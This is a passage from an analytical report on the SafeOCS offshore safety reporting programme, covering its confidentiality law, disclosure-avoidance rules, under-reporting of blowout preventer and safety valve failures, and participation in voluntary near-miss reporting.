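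A drawback of the change is that if a company decides not to join, or leaves an embarrassing event out of its database, its workers can no longer report the missing information to SafeOCS themselves. Someone like the Weatherford technician who worried about Macondo's centralisers might have used the original system.

### What the law forbids

BTS's promise of confidentiality is based mainly on the Confidential Information Protection and Statistical Efficiency Act (CIPSEA), which Congress passed in 2002 and rewrote in 2019. The Act applies when an agency collects information under a pledge of confidentiality and only for statistical purposes. Before uploading a file to SafeOCS, a company must read the pledge and tick a box to accept it.

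After that, BTS may use the file only to describe or analyse groups without identifying their members. The Act treats regulation, law enforcement and court cases as nonstatistical purposes, so nobody may use an identifiable report to fine a company, prosecute it or decide a claim against it. Nobody can obtain the report through a Freedom of Information Act request either.

Under the U.S. Code's *Title 44*, which contains the current text, BTS can disclose an identifiable report for another purpose only if the company consents, the head of the agency approves and no other law prohibits it. The Act also has exceptions that a company might not expect:

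- BTS may give a report to a law enforcement agency to prosecute the sender for submitting false statistical information, where another law makes that an offence.
- Congress keeps whatever power it has to obtain data for a statistical purpose, including to oversee the agency's statistical work.

Neither exception lets a regulator punish a company for an event that it reported honestly.

Protection from subpoenas comes more directly from the Bureau of Transportation Statistics' (BTS) own statute, 49 U.S.C. 6307(b), than from CIPSEA, whose section on confidentiality does not mention subpoenas. BTS cited both laws when it was preparing to launch SafeOCS. Under 6307(b), no other government agency may demand a copy of a company's report, and the report is immune from legal process. If the Chemical Safety Board had sent BTS the kind of subpoena it sent Transocean, BTS could have refused.

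The criminal penalty applies to BTS employees and to outside experts who have sworn to follow the same rules. Someone who reveals a report, knowing that the law forbids it, commits a felony punishable by up to five years in prison, a fine of up to $250,000, or both. The penalty does not cover careless leaks, which BTS tries to prevent with annual confidentiality training and nondisclosure agreements. This section of the law also provides no compensation to a company whose report gets out.

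### One near miss, from the rig to the published report

A hypothetical near miss shows how the voluntary programme works. A hose comes loose on a drilling rig and gas escapes, but a worker stops the job before anything ignites. The rig's owner investigates and records the event in its safety database.

If the rig's owner has joined the programme, it has a written agreement with BTS that sets out what kinds of events it will report, from which dates and in what format. The company uploads its recent records through a secure website or file transfer, usually every month or quarter. The pilot had fields for the material released, the volume, the water depth, the weather and whether anyone had used stop-work authority. It also had fields for how serious the event could have been, what caused it and what the company changed afterwards.

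BTS analysts check the records for errors and convert them to a common format. They also look for duplicates, because the rig's owner and the operator that hired it may both report the loose hose. If the event was serious enough that the law required a report to the regulator, BTS may also get a third version from the regulator.

Next, experts in offshore work review the technical details. One of them, Frank Adamek, spent more than 40 years in the oil and gas industry and led an important part of the recovery effort at Macondo. Someone with his background could notice that a company had blamed the wrong part of a hose, which a statistician might miss. In the pilot, representatives of the participating companies could also join the review teams. BTS protected the data with secure rooms and nondisclosure agreements, which mattered because some reviewers worked for competitors.

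BTS then combines the report of the loose hose with reports of similar events from other companies. After an internal review, a Disclosure Review Board checks whether anyone could identify a company from the draft. BTS reviews the draft once more before publication. The public might learn how many gas releases the companies reported and how often a failed hose or connection caused them. The rig's owner can also get a free, private analysis of its own records to compare with the published figures.

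This takes time. Under the pilot's schedule, companies would send their data in May and June 2018, and the public would receive a report around the end of the year. Some of the events dated from 2014. The participating companies were due to comment on a draft from October to December, but BSEE would not see the report until it was published.

### What the regulator sees, and when

The regulator learns more about reports of equipment failures than about reports of near misses. When an operator reports a failure to SafeOCS, the system automatically emails the regulator the date, the company's name, its identification number if available, and a reference number for the event. The email lets the regulator confirm that the operator has obeyed the reporting rule, but it does not describe what failed or why.

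| Type of report | What the regulator receives when a company reports | What it receives later |
|---|---|---|
| Failed well control equipment | The automated email, and a separate report from the operator with some of the same details | Public dashboards, updated monthly, and published reports |
| Failed production safety valves | The automated email | Public dashboards, updated monthly, and published reports |
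| Near misses and other events in the ISD programme | Nothing from SafeOCS | Published reports |

The company's identity is therefore not secret from the regulator in the two compulsory streams.

The separate report on well control equipment resulted from a long argument about delay. BSEE's *2022 proposed well control rule* (2022) proposed to stop operators from reporting to a third party such as BTS. BSEE complained that it might not learn of some failures and trends until BTS published its annual report, which limited its ability to respond in time. If the same component started failing on several rigs in February, for example, a report the following year would be little help to a crew using it in March.

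The American Petroleum Institute and the other trade associations replied that BSEE already had plenty of information. Its inspectors visited rigs at least every 45 days and watched equipment tests, and operators in the Gulf sent it weekly reports on their wells. BSEE also received manufacturers' investigation reports. The associations said that if BSEE wanted BTS's findings sooner, it should ask BTS to provide them more often. They argued that confidentiality had encouraged companies to report fully and truthfully.

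These arguments partly weaken each other. If BSEE already knew about most failures, companies had less to fear from sending it one more report. But BSEE was right that it was missing something useful if companies told BTS things that BSEE could not learn elsewhere, such as a frank account of the cause. More frequent summaries from BTS would have helped BSEE see trends across many rigs, but not deal with a single dangerous failure on one rig.

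As a compromise, the final rule in 2023 required operators to report to both agencies. The regulator's copy has much weaker protection. At an online meeting that SafeOCS (2025) transcribed, BSEE's Michael Pittman said exemptions in the Freedom of Information Act or the Trade Secrets Act might protect it. Most companies were marking their reports as proprietary for this reason. Pittman also advised them to use the electronic system, because BSEE staff scanned paper reports and sent them through internal email, where a request for records might reach them.

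In February 2026, BSEE proposed ending the duplicate reports to carry out an order from President Trump to remove burdens on energy production. It expected no harm to safety because it would still have access to results and trends, according to the Federal Register (2026). BSEE estimated that the whole proposal, which also covered other paperwork, would save the industry only about $434,000 over ten years. Confidentiality probably matters more to companies than these savings.

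Ending the duplicates would not make equipment reports completely secret. Operators must also notify the manufacturer of a failure, and the manufacturer's employees have not sworn BTS's oath.

### How a total can give a company away

Removing names from a table does not always hide the companies in it. Three companies might report 14, 5 and 1 gas releases in a year, and a statistical agency might publish only the total, 20. The company with 5 can subtract its own releases and learn that the other two had 15 between them. If it guesses that the largest company had all 15, it is wrong by only 1, or about 7 percent of the true figure.

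Statistical agencies often use the p-percent rule to prevent this. They withhold a total if the second-largest contributor could use it to estimate the largest contributor's figure to within a chosen percentage, p. In symbols, if T is the total, x₁ the largest figure and x₂ the second largest, the agency withholds T when:

T − x₁ − x₂ < (p ÷ 100) × x₁

The left side is the remainder, which is what all the smaller companies reported together. The second company's guess is off by this amount, so a larger remainder gives the largest company more protection. The table applies a threshold of 10 percent.

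| Largest company | Second company | Third company | Total | Second company's estimate of the largest | Error | Publish the total? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 5 | 1 | 20 | 15 | 7% | No |
| 14 | 5 | 2 | 21 | 16 | 14% | Yes |
| 14 | 6 | None | 20 | 14 | 0% | No |

The last row shows that an agency cannot safely publish a total for two companies, because each can work out the other's figure exactly. The rule focuses on the second-largest company because that company can estimate the largest one's figure most closely. If its estimate is too rough to reveal the figure, every other company's estimate is too.

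These figures illustrate the method, but BTS may use a different threshold or rule. Agencies often keep their thresholds secret because knowing p would help a company narrow down a withheld figure.

Withholding one number may not be enough. If a table hides the 20 gas releases but shows 30 fires and a total of 50 events, any reader can subtract 30 from 50 to find the hidden number. The agency must then hide another number or merge the two categories, both of which leave the reader with less information.

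Groups of similar companies are often small offshore. The pilot had only one service company, so any figure for service companies alone would have described that company. It had two drilling companies, and each could have worked out the other's figures by subtracting its own from a total for both. Four operators reported more than four-fifths of the equipment failures that SafeOCS recorded in 2017.

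Even when the numbers don't identify a company, details such as a location or a piece of equipment can. SafeOCS warns its staff about these indirect identifiers and about linking records from different files. The regulator publishes its own incident records with operators' names, so if BTS described a fire on a certain date at a certain water depth, a reader might find the same fire in the public records and learn which company had given BTS a frank account of its causes.

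BTS can still publish useful technical findings if it groups equipment carefully. In January 2026 it released a special report on valves that sit inside a well, below the seabed, and shut off the flow in an emergency. Its staff took advice from manufacturers and grouped the valves by design features, so that valves with similar risks could be analysed together even if they came from different makers. An operator can use such a report to check whether its own type of valve tends to fail, without learning whose valves failed.

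### What secrecy costs

An engineer who reads about a problem in a SafeOCS report cannot call the company that solved it. BTS often has to remove the most useful details, because an unusual well or rare equipment can identify its owner.

Secrecy also prevents BTS from sending a company's records to the regulator, even if they show the same barrier failing month after month and BTS's experts fear a blowout. CIPSEA's confidentiality section has no exception for an urgent threat to life. BTS could ask the company for permission to share the records, or publish a general warning that did not identify anyone, but the company could refuse and the warning might not reach the rig in time.

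This restriction is easier to justify for near misses than for failed equipment. Companies do not have to report near misses to SafeOCS, so if the regulator could use the reports for enforcement, many companies would probably stop sending them and the regulator would gain very little. In the pilot, CIPSEA and the agreements with BTS resolved the nine companies' legal concerns about sharing. Operators have to report failed equipment whether or not BTS keeps the details secret. Secrecy may still encourage them to write more about the causes, but the regulator gives up information that it could otherwise demand.

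Outsiders also have difficulty checking the reports. Researchers can apply to study the voluntary data, according to the National Science Foundation's *SafeOCS Industry Safety Data Reporting*, an entry in a federal catalogue. They must work at BTS, use the data only for statistics and publish only results aggregated enough to meet its confidentiality standards. The file has no public version. A researcher could therefore find a mistake in BTS's calculations, but would struggle to find an event a company had left out. Danenberger could compare the Center for Offshore Safety's list of deaths with the regulator's, but no public list of near misses exists to compare with SafeOCS's.

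## How well does mandatory reporting of failed equipment work?

SafeOCS's mandatory reports of failed equipment are easier to check than its near-miss reports, because a failed valve often appears in other government records, such as an inspector's citation or an application to repair the well. BTS compares these records with the reports it receives and has found that operators leave out a large share of the failures they are legally required to report.

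### What counts as a failure

The mandatory reporting programs for well control equipment and production safety valves both define a failure as "any condition that prevents the equipment from meeting the functional specification". The Bureau of Transportation Statistics' *Oil and Gas Production Safety System Events* (2023) reproduces this definition and the test limits for each valve.

The definition includes very small faults. A surface safety valve, which sits on top of the well, fails its monthly test if it leaks at all. The main type of safety valve below the seabed is allowed to leak up to 400 cubic centimetres of liquid a minute, and operators test it only every six months.

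| What the operator must do | Well control equipment | Production safety valves |
|---|---|---|
| Give written notice of the failure | Within 30 days of discovering it | Within 30 days of discovering it |
| Investigate and analyse the failure | Start within 90 days of the failure and finish within 120 days of starting | Finish within 120 days of the failure |
| Report any resulting change in design or procedures | Within 30 days of the change | Within 30 days of the change |

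The regulations give little detail about the failure analysis. It must determine the cause, and the operator must document the results and any corrective action. Otherwise, operators follow the reporting procedures in industry standards. In practice, some analyses only identify an obvious cause, while in others the manufacturer examines the failed part on shore.

### Fewer reports, but why?

Operators have had to report failures of well control equipment since 28 July 2016. The number of reports depends partly on how much drilling takes place, so BTS also calculates a rate. It counts "BOP days", the days on which a rig's well control equipment could have failed, whether in use or during maintenance and testing. For a rig with two blowout preventers, BTS multiplies the days by 1.69 because the rig has more parts that can fail. In 2023 operators reported 337 failures in 16,365 BOP days:

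337 ÷ 16,365 × 1,000 = 20.6 failures per 1,000 BOP days

The 2016 figures come from the Bureau of Transportation Statistics' *Blowout Prevention System Safety* (2018), and the rest come from its *Well Control Equipment Systems Safety* (2023).

| Year | Reported failures | BOP days | Failures per 1,000 BOP days | Operators that reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 (from 28 July) | 821 | 6,711 | 122.3 | 14 of 20 |
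| 2017 | 1,431 | 17,467 | 81.9 | 18 of 28 |
| 2018 | 1,197 | 18,389 | 65.1 | 14 of 30 |
| 2019 | 995 | 18,305 | 54.4 | 13 of 29 |
| 2020 | 664 | 14,068 | 47.2 | 14 of 27 |
| 2021 | 418 | 13,264 | 31.5 | 12 of 21 |
| 2022 | 520 | 15,908 | 32.7 | 14 of 24 |
| 2023 | 337 | 16,365 | 20.6 | 9 of 22 |

BTS revises these figures as it receives more information. It first counted 1,129 failures for 2017, about a fifth fewer than its current count. If the 2023 count grows in the same proportion, that year's rate will rise to about 26 and still be the lowest.

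The rate fell by three-quarters between 2017 and 2023. BTS regards the 2023 figure as a sign of better performance, and at least one improvement is well documented. In 2018, operators began reporting valves whose sealing plates were losing the nickel that bound their hard coating. Investigations traced this to the demineralised water that crews used to make the control fluid. Reports of the problem peaked at 97 in 2020 and fell to two in 2023. Most of that fall came before BSEE issued a safety alert about the problem in June 2022, so manufacturers' bulletins and earlier SafeOCS reports may have helped more than the alert did.

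Failures fell by 327 between 2020 and 2023, and the nickel problem accounts for 95 of that drop. It doesn't explain any of the drop since 2017, because the problem had not yet appeared in 2017.

Serious failures have fallen much less than the total. If a fault in a blowout preventer (BOP) is serious enough, the crew must stop work and take the BOP out of service for repair, which the industry calls a stack pull. Since 2019, BTS has searched operators' weekly reports to the regulator for stack pulls that nobody reported to SafeOCS. Subsea stack pulls fell from 8 in 2019 to 7 in 2023, a drop of about 23 percent after adjusting for days in operation. Over the same period, reported subsea failures of all kinds fell by 72 percent per BOP day.

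Stack pulls are few, and their number varies a lot (there were only three in 2021). Better maintenance might also prevent minor faults without preventing serious ones. But if the equipment had really become almost four times as reliable, stack pulls would probably have fallen further. Some operators probably also became less thorough about reporting minor failures.

There is some evidence against this. Since 2020, operators have reported more subsea failures during operations to SafeOCS than BTS could find in the weekly reports, which BTS takes as a sign of more complete reporting. But about 90 percent of reported subsea failures happen outside operations, when crews are maintaining, inspecting or testing the equipment, and these failures are harder to check.

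### Four operators with most of the reports

In 2017, 18 of the 25 operators that BTS then counted as active reported at least one failure. Four of them supplied 81.8 percent of the reports but drilled only 32.7 percent of the 153 new wells.

| | Reported failures | New wells | Failures per well |
|---|---|---|---|
| The four operators | 924 | 50 | 18.5 |
| All other operators | 205 | 103 | 2.0 |

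The four operators therefore reported about nine times as many failures per well as everyone else. Much of the difference may come from the equipment rather than from other operators hiding failures. A blowout preventer on the seabed has to work by remote control and has many backup parts, so a typical subsea system has about 4,000 components, compared with about 480 in a typical surface system. If the four operators drilled mainly in deep water and the others mainly in shallow water, a large gap would be normal. Deepwater wells can also take longer, which gives the equipment more time to fail.

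A fairer comparison covers only subsea equipment and measures activity in BOP days instead of wells. The four operators with the most subsea reports supplied 84.4 percent of them and accounted for 67.8 percent of the activity. Per BOP day, they reported about 2.6 times as many failures as the other operators.

Equipment type and time on the well thus seem to explain most, but not all, of the ninefold gap. The real subsea gap may also be wider than 2.6, because the Bureau of Transportation Statistics (BTS) left out rigs with no reported failures. In 2017, 14 of the 59 rigs working in the Gulf reported no failures of any equipment. BTS figures for 2017 to 2023 show a similar difference between two operators with about the same level of activity. BTS lists equipment, procedures, maintenance and possible under-reporting as explanations but can't separate them.

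An operator may file many reports because it tests more carefully, so a high count doesn't necessarily mean it is less safe. BTS found some support for this in 2017. Two of the 11 subsea rigs that reported more than their share of failures outside operations later had a stack pull, compared with five of the 15 that reported less than their share. But with so few rigs, chance alone would produce a difference at least this large in the same direction about a third of the time.

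### The failures nobody reported

Stack pulls give the clearest evidence of under-reporting. Operators did not report 51 of the 115 known stack pulls from 2019 to 2023 (about 44 percent) to SafeOCS. BTS found the missing ones in the weekly well reports. For surface equipment, operators left out half of the stack pulls, 42 of 84.

These operators had described the stack pulls in their weekly reports to the regulator, so they were not hiding them. They may not have thought of the pulls as failures. More than half of surface stack pulls involve the annular packing element, a large rubber ring that closes around the drill pipe and wears out with use. Operators often seem to replace it only when it fails a pressure test, and a crew could easily regard the replacement as routine maintenance.

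Staffing may matter too. Subsea rigs have full-time engineers for this equipment, while on surface rigs the drill crew and the mechanic maintain it alongside their other work. Contractors on shore often repair surface equipment between jobs, and faults they find while no operator is hiring the equipment are less likely to be reported to SafeOCS.

Operators are no better at reporting failures of production safety valves. To find unreported failures, BTS searches five kinds of record that the regulator already holds:

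- citations that inspectors issue when they find a faulty valve
- weekly reports on well work
- monthly production reports
- applications to modify a well
- records of incidents

Experts at the Bureau of Transportation Statistics match these records to the reports in SafeOCS and exclude ordinary maintenance. The bureau's *Oil and Gas Production Safety System Events* (2020) concluded that operators had failed to report 71 of 172 failures that year, or 41 percent; later figures are worse.

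| Year | Known valve failures | Reported to SafeOCS | Not reported | Records BTS added to its search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 215 | 115 | 47% | Citations, weekly well reports |
| 2018 | 266 | 204 | 23% | |
| 2019 | 351 | 225 | 36% | Monthly production reports |
| 2020 | 172 | 101 | 41% | Applications to modify a well |
| 2021 | 214 | 114 | 47% | Incident records |
| 2022 | 153 | 69 | 55% | |
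| 2023 | 194 | 95 | 51% | |

BTS searched more records after 2018 and found more missing reports as a result, so the rise does not prove that operators became less honest. From 2021 to 2023 it used the same sources, and the share of reports that were missing stayed at around half.

Even this is a minimum, because BTS can't count a failure that appears in none of the records. In 2023 the regulator's records contained 117 valve failures, and operators had reported only 18 of them to SafeOCS, or 15 percent. If operators reported the same share of all their failures, the 95 reports would represent about 620 failures:

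95 × 117 ÷ 18 ≈ 620

The estimate of 620 is rough because it assumes that operators are equally likely to report a failure whether or not it is in the regulator's records. They may skip failures they think the regulator already knows about, in which case 620 is too high.

The citations support this explanation. Inspectors cited operators for 57 valve failures in 2023, and the operators reported only nine of them to SafeOCS. Fear of the regulator can't explain why the other 48 went unreported, since its own inspectors had already found them. Some operators may have seen a second report as pointless, and others may not have known they had to file one. Ten operators with known valve failures reported none to SafeOCS that year, though several of the larger ones had reported failures in earlier years and so knew how to do it.

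Promising confidentiality will not persuade an operator that sees no point in filling in the form. Enforcement might, but the regulator has little information to act on because SafeOCS's automatic email does not identify the failed valve. BTS knows which reports are missing, but CIPSEA would probably prevent it from naming the companies to the regulator.

The regulator could ask for the SafeOCS reference number whenever an operator responds to a citation for a failed valve or describes a stack pull in its weekly report. Inspectors could then confirm that a SafeOCS report exists without reading it.

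### "Wear and tear"

Many of the reports that do arrive contain very little information about why the equipment failed. The most common cause given in both streams is "wear and tear". In 2023 operators gave this as the cause for 15 surface safety valves that had failed within a year of installation or a major repair. In nine cases, the same part of the same valve had already failed in the previous 12 months. When a part wears out that quickly, there is probably an underlying cause, such as sand in the well or a poor repair.

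Operators rarely looked for a root cause. Seven of the nine repeated failures were internal leaks in valves that should have lasted at least five years. For these seven, SafeOCS received no formal root cause analysis and no plan to prevent another failure.

The analyses of well control equipment have similar gaps. In 2017 BTS expected a formal root cause analysis after every stack pull, but operators sent only 12 of the 18 failed parts ashore for examination. In 2023 BTS received an analysis for 14 of 55 surface failures, and just two recommended a specific way to prevent a repeat. Some "lessons learned" were only advice to continue testing and monitoring.

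A better investigation can reveal a design fault, as it did for a valve that controls gas injection. The valve leaked, and technicians from the operator and the manufacturer found grit in the grease. They rebuilt the valve, but it leaked again three months later. This time the manufacturer helped to investigate, concluded that the design was at fault, and changed the materials. If the operator had written "wear and tear" and fitted the same parts, other users of the valve would not have learned about the fault.

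BTS has tried to get better answers by revising its form for well control equipment. According to SafeOCS, the revisions in January 2025 and January 2026 introduced clearer menus and fewer free-text boxes. Menus make reports easier to compare, but they don't ensure that operators investigate failures.

### Who should receive the reports?

Since 2016 the government has repeatedly changed its mind about whether the regulator should receive its own copy of reports on well control equipment.

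| Rule or proposal | Who receives the report, besides the manufacturer | Government's reason |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 rule | BSEE in the text of the rule, but BTS under an agreement between the two | To learn from failures after Macondo |
| 2019 rule | BTS, as BSEE's designated third party | To make clear where reports should go |
| 2022 proposal | BSEE only | To learn of failures and trends sooner |
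| 2023 rule | Both | To give BSEE prompt notice while BTS continues its analysis |
| 2026 proposal | BTS only | To remove duplicate paperwork |

Some operators followed the 2016 rule rather than the agreement and sent their reports to BSEE, which passed them to BTS. CIPSEA did not protect those reports.

The February 2026 proposal would largely restore the 2019 arrangement. It would also give operators 120 days instead of 90 to start an analysis, so that they would be less likely to have to bring a blowout preventer to the surface early. The estimated saving is $434,412 over ten years, or just under $2,000 a year per operator if shared equally among the 22 active in 2023. Part of that saving would come from a separate change to paperwork about independent inspectors (Federal Register, 2026).

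BSEE complained in 2022 that it learned of trends too late. The notice doesn't explain why this is no longer a problem. Public comments closed on 25 March 2026, and the proposal had not taken effect by 11 August.

The data give little support to the trade associations' argument that confidentiality encourages full reporting. Operators send reports on production safety valves to BTS rather than the regulator, and about half are missing. Under the rule, reports on well control equipment also went only to BTS for most of the period in which operators failed to report 51 stack pulls.

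This does not prove that operators would report more if BSEE received a copy. They might report less, or describe the causes of failures less frankly. Data from the years since the 2023 rule should provide some evidence, but the Bureau of Transportation Statistics has been slow to publish it. In August 2026 the newest annual reports on its *Precursor Safety Data Publications* page were still those for 2023. The monthly dashboards are more up to date, but no annual report yet covers a full year of reporting to both agencies.

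On balance, there is a good case for keeping BSEE's copy. It costs very little, and the regulator can compare it with the weekly well reports to see which stack pulls an operator has left out. If the proposal becomes final, the regulator will lose its easiest way to enforce the duty.

### What the reports are good for

Incomplete reports can still reveal a faulty product. In 2023 operators reported ten failures of the telescopic joint, up from one the year before. This joint is a sliding section of the riser that lets a floating rig move up and down with the waves. All ten joints had seals of the wrong material or size, and at least six failed in their first year. One leaked 48 barrels of salty well fluid into the sea before the crew stopped it by closing the blowout preventer. The manufacturer has since redesigned the joint.

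The reports also allowed BTS to publish a special report in January 2026 on safety valves inside wells. Hydraulic pressure from the surface holds these valves open, and if the pressure is lost, a flap closes and stops the flow. The valves are especially important on productive wells. In 2023, five of the six valves that failed to close on wells producing more than 1,000 barrels of oil equivalent a day were of this type.

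The special report examines failures from 2017 to 2024 in valves that are part of a well's tubing. Repairing one can mean pulling the tubing out of the well, so operators have good reason to choose a reliable design. But one operator may have too few failures to compare designs, and each manufacturer sells its own models under its own names. By grouping similar models, BTS could study how design, operating conditions and maintenance affected the valves as companies drilled in deeper water.

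Such comparisons depend on how fully users report failures and on an accurate count of the valves in service. If two designs fail equally often, but users of the first report every failure and users of the second report half, the first will look twice as likely to fail. BTS left failure rates out of its 2023 annual report because it was still checking the valve count with BSEE.

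## Who takes part in voluntary near-miss reporting, and what has it taught?

The Industry Safety Data (ISD) programme, the voluntary part of SafeOCS, collects near-miss records from companies that choose to send them. By 2022, the operators that had agreed to send records produced about nine-tenths of the Gulf of Mexico's oil and gas, but they were fewer than half of the producing operators. The Bureau of Transportation Statistics (BTS) has published little from their records.

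### Joining the programme

To join, a company signs a memorandum of agreement with BTS that covers, among other things, the analysis the company wants and the rights it keeps over its data. The company can then send records in its own format, and BTS translates them into common fields.

The Bureau of Transportation Statistics (BTS) calls this translation "mapping". Its report on the programme's pilot, *Industry Safety Data Program for the Oil and Gas Industry* (2019), describes the steps. Analysts decide whether a record describes an event with consequences, an event without any, or an unsafe act or condition. They assign it to one or more categories, such as fires or dropped objects, and enter any consequences. Then they note the location, what the crew was doing and the cause.

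One company might type "spanner fell from derrick, nobody hurt" into a text box, while another chooses "dropped object, near miss" from a menu. After mapping, both records are dropped objects without consequences, so BTS can count them together.

Mapping works less well when companies disagree about what a word means. Some of the pilot companies treated handling drill pipe as routine work, while BTS formally classes it as mechanical lifting. Such differences may partly explain why "normal/routine" was the most common activity recorded at the time of an event. Redactions and spreadsheet formatting also caused problems, so Collia and Moreau (2019), in *SafeOCS Industry Safety Data*, asked companies to leave useful details unredacted and avoid merged or hidden cells.

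### The nine-company pilot

The pilot covered events from 2014 to 2017. Safety specialists from the nine companies held 16 group meetings with BTS over nearly two years, mainly to agree on which data fields to collect. They took 15 of their 18 cause categories from the Center for Offshore Safety (COS) and added leadership, human factors and human performance.

The companies sent far more records than BTS could use.

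| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Records that BTS received | Just over 130,000 |
| Events left in the Gulf data, without duplicates | 9,668 |
| Events on land, which BTS excluded | 656 |
| Offshore events unrelated to work, which BTS excluded | 381 |
| Events that BTS analysed | 8,631 |

About 80 percent of the 8,631 events in the pilot data had consequences, so most were not near misses. This is the reverse of the "safety triangle" BTS uses to illustrate the programme, in which there are many near misses and unsafe conditions for each serious accident.

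Part of the explanation is that "consequences" included very minor ones. Almost 85 percent of the injuries needed only first aid or no treatment. BTS also left out the few records it received of workers observing each other's behaviour, and several companies kept such observations in separate databases that they did not send. Even so, 1,757 events without consequences is a small number. Spread over nine companies and four years, it comes to about one per company per week:

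1,757 ÷ (9 × 4) ≈ 49 a year

Large offshore companies probably have many more near misses than that. Either their workers did not report them or the companies did not pass them on.

BTS warned that the results described only the nine companies and did not represent the industry. Two of them supplied a large share of the events, so a pattern in the totals may reflect only those two. The pilot did achieve its main aim of showing that BTS could combine records from very different databases.

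### Dropped objects, laundry fires and kicks

Just over half of the events concerned personal safety, and about 800 of these involved a dropped object. Crews dropped things most often during mechanical lifting. When they dropped things during drilling and other well work, the most common result was property damage. Many other drops during this work did no harm, and BTS thought one reason might be "red zones", which are areas marked to warn workers to watch for moving loads and heavy equipment.

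This is plausible, but it cannot be confirmed from the pilot because BTS did not compare rigs with and without red zones. A drop that injured no one may still have been dangerous, so Collia and Moreau encouraged companies to use each object's weight and the distance it fell to estimate the injury it could have caused. In July 2024, BTS and BSEE staff presented an analysis of dropped objects in the database to an industry forum on preventing such drops, according to SafeOCS.

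Slips and trips accounted for 58 percent of falls. Falls from a height accounted for only 25 percent but caused more serious injuries. Many falls resulted from faults in the metal grating that forms platform walkways, which gives platform managers something specific to inspect.

The findings on fires were also specific. Fires in engine rooms mostly started when insulation ignited on hot exhaust pipes. In the living quarters, many involved clothes dryers. Some dryers malfunctioned, some towels were still smouldering after workers took them out, and some workers left banned cigarette lighters in their laundry.

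Few of these results would surprise a rig supervisor, and most have little to do with blowouts. The 1,072 process safety events are more relevant. About 80 involved well control, and around half of those were kicks. By comparison, the regulator counted eight losses of well control on the entire OCS in its 2014 to 2017 fiscal years, according to figures reproduced by the National Academies.

The best argument for collecting voluntary data is that nine companies recorded about ten times as many well control problems as the regulator counted losses of control across the whole industry. The two counts measure different things, though, since a crew that handles a kick properly keeps control of the well.

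The pilot collected too little detail about near misses to make full use of them. The fields Collia and Pittman listed in July 2018 included how many minutes a fire burned and whether a dropped object went overboard, but none was specific to well control. BTS could find out how long a crew took to notice a kick only if the company mentioned it in the description or the investigation. Macondo's kick of 8 March was such an important warning because of how long the crew took to notice it.

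Information about causes was also incomplete. A quarter of the events had no recorded cause. For the rest, BTS entered a single cause unless the company had supplied more. If a tired worker tripped on a broken step, BTS might record the worker's tiredness or the step as the cause, but not both. The most common causes related to people, except in pipeline work, but recording several causes for each event might have given a different result.

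### What were the 3 and 59 percent?

In July 2018 BSEE's director, Scott Angelle, said his bureau had "inherited a program with a three percent participation rate" and raised it to 59 percent (BSEE (2018)). He did not say what these were percentages of. The remark accompanied a report on failed blowout preventers. Operators were required to report such failures, and 18 of 25 had done so, but that is 72 percent, not 59.

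The figures were almost certainly shares of production. Offshore Engineer's *US Outlook* gives the same starting point, 3 percent, and defines it as participating operators' share of OCS production in 2016. That share reached 85 percent in 2018.

BSEE later put the rise at 4 percent to 86 percent, "a 2,766 percent increase". The increase fits a starting point of 3 percent, not 4:

(86 − 3) ÷ 3 × 100 ≈ 2,767 percent

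(86 − 4) ÷ 4 × 100 = 2,050 percent

BSEE therefore seems to have been using the same series throughout, with some careless rounding.

| Date | Participation | What the figure measures |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 3% | Participating operators' share of OCS production |
| July 2018 | 59% | Not stated, but probably the same |
| 2018 | 85% | Participating operators' share of OCS production |
| June 2019 | 86% | Not stated, but probably the same |
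| May 2022 | 92% | Share of the Gulf's 2020 production from 16 operators that had agreed to take part |
| May 2022 | 87% | The same 16 operators' share of 2021 production |

The last two rows come from the National Academies, which counted 22 participating companies in May 2022. The figure fell from 92 to 87 percent because the same operators produced a smaller share of the Gulf's output in 2021, not because any left the programme.

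### Sixteen operators out of 39

About 39 operators were producing oil or gas on the OCS at the end of 2021. If all 16 participating operators were among them, the programme had recruited 41 percent of producing operators:

16 ÷ 39 × 100 ≈ 41 percent

The 23 or so producing operators that did not participate accounted for only 13 percent of the Gulf's output in 2021. On average, a participating operator produced nearly ten times as much as one of these. Only about half of the operators that held leases were producing anything, so the 16 participants were about a fifth of all leaseholding operators.

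Production is a poor measure of how much danger the programme covers. A falling pipe can kill someone on a platform that produces little oil. At the start of 2022, 1,611 of the Gulf's 1,684 production platforms stood in less than 500 feet of water, and their average age was over 37 years. The National Academies note that smaller operators with fewer resources tend to run the older shallow-water sites. A programme that recruits the biggest producers first can reach 87 percent of production and still miss many of these platforms.

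The share of production also doesn't measure participation by contractors, who work more than 85 percent of the hours on the OCS. Only six of the 22 companies were not operators. That low count overstates the gap in the data, because an operator's database may include accidents involving its contractors, and BTS checks for events that both have reported. But contractors have records that operators never see, such as most of Halliburton's failed cement tests for Macondo.

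### From signature to data

The National Academies' chapter gives no count of how many of the 22 companies that agreed to share data had sent any. The National Academies first write that the companies had made "commitments" to share their complete databases of incidents. In their conclusions, they make the stronger claim that companies representing 92 percent of production "are now providing" data.

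All nine pilot companies sent data, but some left out whole years. An outsider cannot tell a company with few near misses from one that uploads only a small part of its records.

BTS could partly check this by comparing reports of fires, which operators must also send to the regulator. If an operator reported ten fires to the regulator but only four to SafeOCS, its near-miss records would probably be incomplete too. BTS could also publish the number of companies that sent data each year, without naming them.

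Federal agencies generally need permission from the White House budget office before they collect the same information from many companies. According to OMB.report, a website that tracks these permissions, the one for the ISD form expired in November 2021 and the budget office reinstated it in March 2023. The count of 22 companies dates from the middle of this gap, and it is unclear whether they kept sending records during it.

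The programme's public dashboard gives more reason for doubt. BTS opened it in February 2022 with combined data for 2018 to 2020, and last updated it on 6 April 2023. SafeOCS says in a notice that BTS has paused updates "due to data disclosure limitations". BTS is looking for new participants to make it harder for readers to work out which companies supplied the data. The dashboard already replaces any count below five with an asterisk.

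If 22 companies were regularly sending complete databases, BTS could probably publish some broad totals safely. The pause therefore suggests that few companies were sending recent data, or that one or two supplied most of it, as in the pilot. SafeOCS's current programme page, *About ISD*, invites every company on the OCS to join but does not give the number of participants.

### Counts without hours

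Even complete records would not show whether offshore work was becoming safer, because BTS publishes the number of events but not the hours worked. The National Academies identify this as a major gap.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Dropped objects reported | 200 | 300 |
| Hours worked at participating companies | 20 million | 40 million |
| Dropped objects per 200,000 hours | 2.0 | 1.5 |

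The count rises by half because more companies have joined, but the rate falls by a quarter. A reader who saw only the first row would think lifting had become more dangerous.

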